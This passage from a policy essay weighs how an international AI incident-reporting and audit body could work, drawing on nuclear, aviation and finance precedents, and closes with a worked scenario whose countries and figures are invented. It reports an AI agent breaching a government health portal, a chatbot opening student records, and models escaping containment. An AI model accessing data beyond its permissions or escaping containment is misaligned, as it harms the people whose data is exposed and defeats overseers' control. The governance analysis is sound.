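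The companies also hold most of the evidence. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Incidents can also go unrecorded without anyone wishing to hide them. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), the AI auditor August describes finding that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records. Engineers had noticed and fixed the problem, but had written no report because nobody had asked for one.

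Nuclear inspectors also depended on other people for evidence, so this last difference is smaller than it seems. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that intelligence agencies and whistleblowers helped expose the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran. A safe way for employees to report concerns could matter as much to an AI overseer as any chip meter.

### Two governments with different interests

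The United States and the Soviet Union could support nuclear inspections during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Trager and colleagues doubt that today's great powers share a similar interest in AI. A government might use inspections to find out what a rival's best companies can do, and the rival would try to prevent it.

Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, draws a similar lesson from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons. If he is right, a strong agreement on AI will have to wait until the United States and China both see an advantage in restraint.

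Governments that disagree about AI could still agree on something narrower. At the Chicago aviation conference of 1944, the United States wanted open competition between airlines, and Britain wanted an authority that would allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled this, but technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) grew out of those agreements. Regroup Playbook suggests a similar split for AI, with common safety rules handled in one forum and the dispute over chip exports in another. Such a split may be harder to achieve now, because Britain and the United States were wartime allies, and sharing a weather report reveals less than explaining how an AI model escaped from a test.

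Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is still useful despite the differences. Knowing why an inspection system would fail for AI helps in designing another one, and nuclear history shows that governments have seriously considered ideas that later seemed impossibly bold. Baker concludes in one of the reviewed studies that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on chips and start developing the methods early. This is a reasonable argument for research, but it does not help a body that has to start work before the methods exist.

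### Months against decades

Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold (2¹⁰) in five years, roughly the time ICAO's mandatory audits took to win wide acceptance. Rules based on a fixed amount of computing therefore age quickly, and a body that needed a treaty amendment to update them could not keep up. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The EU's law sets its threshold at 10²⁵, and Ansari cites advice to raise it to 10²⁶.

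Some bodies gained authority quickly. The WTO's Appellate Body and ICAO's auditors applied rules that governments already knew, and the FATF could change its rules without waiting for parliaments to approve the changes. All three relied on outsiders to penalize noncompliance.

A shock can also produce new duties quickly. *IPS Journal* mentions the International Energy Agency, which governments set up about a year after the 1973 oil embargo. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the nuclear accident conventions among its models for AI. Governments adopted the early notification convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect the following month. They could act this quickly partly because the duty was so limited. The convention requires a state to warn others of an accident that could send radiation across borders,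 but gives nobody a right to inspect the reactor.

Australia moved at a similar pace. On 10 November 2026, about two months after learning of the breach of its health portal, the government announced that it would legislate for outside evaluation of advanced models, rapid incident reports and a regulator with power to impose penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law or starting date yet, and that the government has not said which companies the rules would cover. The announcement shows how fast a government can decide to act, but it will take longer to find out whether companies obey.

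### False comfort or a useful beginning

A weak AI oversight body may be worse than none. If it audited only what companies chose to show, it could give false assurance, as the IAEA did about Iraq before 1991, and governments might postpone stronger laws as a result. Its staff would also need years to build a reputation, and by then the models they had learned to test would be obsolete. If the American or Chinese government objected, the body could lose access to most leading developers within a day.

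Supporters can reply that an overseer can check whether a company kept its test systems off the internet, recorded failures and reported them on time. It does not have to measure how dangerous a model is, and auditors can learn to make these checks without understanding everything a model can do. The questions also stay much the same when a new model replaces an old one. There are also few companies to watch. Belfield thinks oversight could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest, while ICAO has to audit more than 190 governments.

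The supporters' case is more convincing for incident reports and containment than for judging whether a model is safe to release. The sceptics are right that nobody should treat a clean audit of incident reports and containment as a finding that a model is safe to release. An overseer could make this mistake less likely by stating in every report which systems its auditors did not see, as the IAEA now does about Iran.

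### Choices for the founders

The first findings should concern duties that people can check without settling how risky AI is. For example, they can compare dates to check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours. Such a finding must still require something of the company. August would start by requiring companies to register advanced models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their released products.

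Deciding what to publish is harder. Airlines and pilots report mistakes partly because, as Regroup Playbook explains, aviation separates accident investigation from legal blame, except in cases such as gross negligence. Australia's review of the OpenAI breach recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not mention limits on how officials may use the reports. A sensible compromise would be to keep near misses confidential, publish the patterns without names, and name a company only if it fails to correct a serious fault by a deadline. ICAO handles significant safety concerns in much the same way. Some details would have to stay secret for longer, because a description of how an agent broke out could help someone repeat it.

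Several groups could give companies a reason to act on an oversight body's findings. Regulators with legal powers, such as the European Commission, are the most obvious. Courts could also use an audit to decide whether a company had been careless. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes this point about the voluntary White House accord, and adds that the US Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break public promises. However, companies choose their own auditors under the accord, and those auditors may hesitate to upset a customer.

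Insurers and corporate buyers could refuse to deal with a developer that had failed an audit. They increasingly ask for independent evidence about AI products, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The article relies partly on research cited by BSI, a standards company that sells assessments of AI products. Cloud and chip suppliers could exert the most pressure by cutting off computing power. But some of the largest cloud companies also build AI models or have invested in companies that do, so it would be unwise to let them decide alone when to cut off a competitor.

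The founders would also have to give powerful states enough influence to make them join, without letting any of them stop the work. Trager and colleagues list weighted voting, permanent seats and decisions by consensus as ways to give states that influence. Consensus is the riskiest, because it allowed single governments to leave two courts without judges. A permanent seat without a veto is safer. The IAEA's Board, for example, reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The body's members should also stay in office until their successors take over, as the judges of the West African court do.

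After a serious incident, members should have to review the body's powers within a fixed period and vote on any changes by majority or two-thirds. Otherwise a government can delay until the alarm has passed. Technical rules should be even easier to change, which is why the 2025 draft agreement leaves inspection methods to a technical body. Governments will probably accept this flexibility only within limits agreed in advance, so the founding text would need to state which powers members can extend and which require a new treaty.

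No voting rule can stop a government from ordering the companies on its territory to withhold their models. Washington, for example, ordered companies to withhold theirs from Britain's institute in September 2026. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring every certified country to write the trade restrictions into its own law, so that enforcement would continue unless governments acted to stop it. They admit that if a few large markets left, others could follow. The 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax, for example, unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States from it, according to *IPS Journal*.

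### An illustration: five years of an incident and audit body

The countries, companies and figures in this example are invented. Twelve governments create an international body that keeps a register of AI incidents and employs auditors. Each passes a law requiring developers that sell in its market to report serious incidents within 72 hours and open their test systems to the auditors. National regulators penalize developers that don't comply. Eight companies build the most advanced models, six in one country and two in another, and neither country joins the body.

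In its first year, the body receives 50 reports, which show that five of the eight developers made the same mistake of leaving a supposedly closed test network connected to the internet. The body publishes the fault without naming anyone and gives the companies 90 days to fix it. Four do so, and the fifth follows after a regulator writes to it. The body's authority is still narrow, because it has reached only the companies with the fault. The following year, it begins to influence others, as corporate customers copy the requirement into their contracts and a smaller developer that has never had an incident adopts it on its lawyers' advice.

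Suppose the body had instead begun by declaring one company's newest model too dangerous to sell. There is no agreed test for that. The company publishes a reply from its own experts, the twelve regulators disagree about whom to believe, and the model stays on sale. Lawyers for the other developers then advise them to report only what the law requires, and the auditors stop hearing about near misses.

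The second decision comes in the third year, when an employee reveals that one developer concealed an escape by an unreleased model. The auditors had given the company a good report a few months earlier, because their mandate did not cover models still in development. The body's charter lets two-thirds of its members extend the audits after a serious incident. Nine of the twelve vote to do so, and the auditors find two more concealed cases. The regulators fine the company, and the other developers start searching their own records before the auditors arrive.

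If the charter had required unanimity, a single government hoping to host the company's next data centre could have blocked the change. The auditors would have kept their old mandate, and everyone would have known that a favourable report meant little.

In the fifth year, the auditors tell a company to postpone a new model until the company repairs its containment system. The delay would cost it $600 million. The company earns $8 billion a year in the twelve markets and estimates a 20 per cent chance that regulators will suspend its sales for six months if it refuses. The expected loss from refusing is therefore 0.2 × $4 billion, or $800 million, so the company prefers to comply.

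The company's home government then forbids it to give the auditors any more information and threatens a $300 million penalty. Complying would now cost the company $900 million, and it would rather refuse. The twelve governments make the third decision. If they announce that they will enforce the law together, and the company raises its estimate of the chance of a suspension to 30 per cent, the expected cost of refusing is $1.2 billion. The company again has reason to comply, and to ask its home government for an exemption. That government may then prefer to negotiate for a seat on the oversight body.

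Suppose the governments split, and members that account for half of the sales exempt the company to avoid a trade dispute. Even at a 30 per cent chance of suspension, the expected loss falls to $600 million, and the company refuses. The remaining members can change its decision only by raising the chance of suspension above 45 per cent. Some of them will probably grant exemptions too, because their own businesses want the new model.

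Even in the successful version, the body has little leverage over the two developers in the second country. They sell mostly at home, so losing access to the twelve markets would hardly hurt them. After five years they have filed three incident reports between them, and the auditors cannot tell how many they should have filed.
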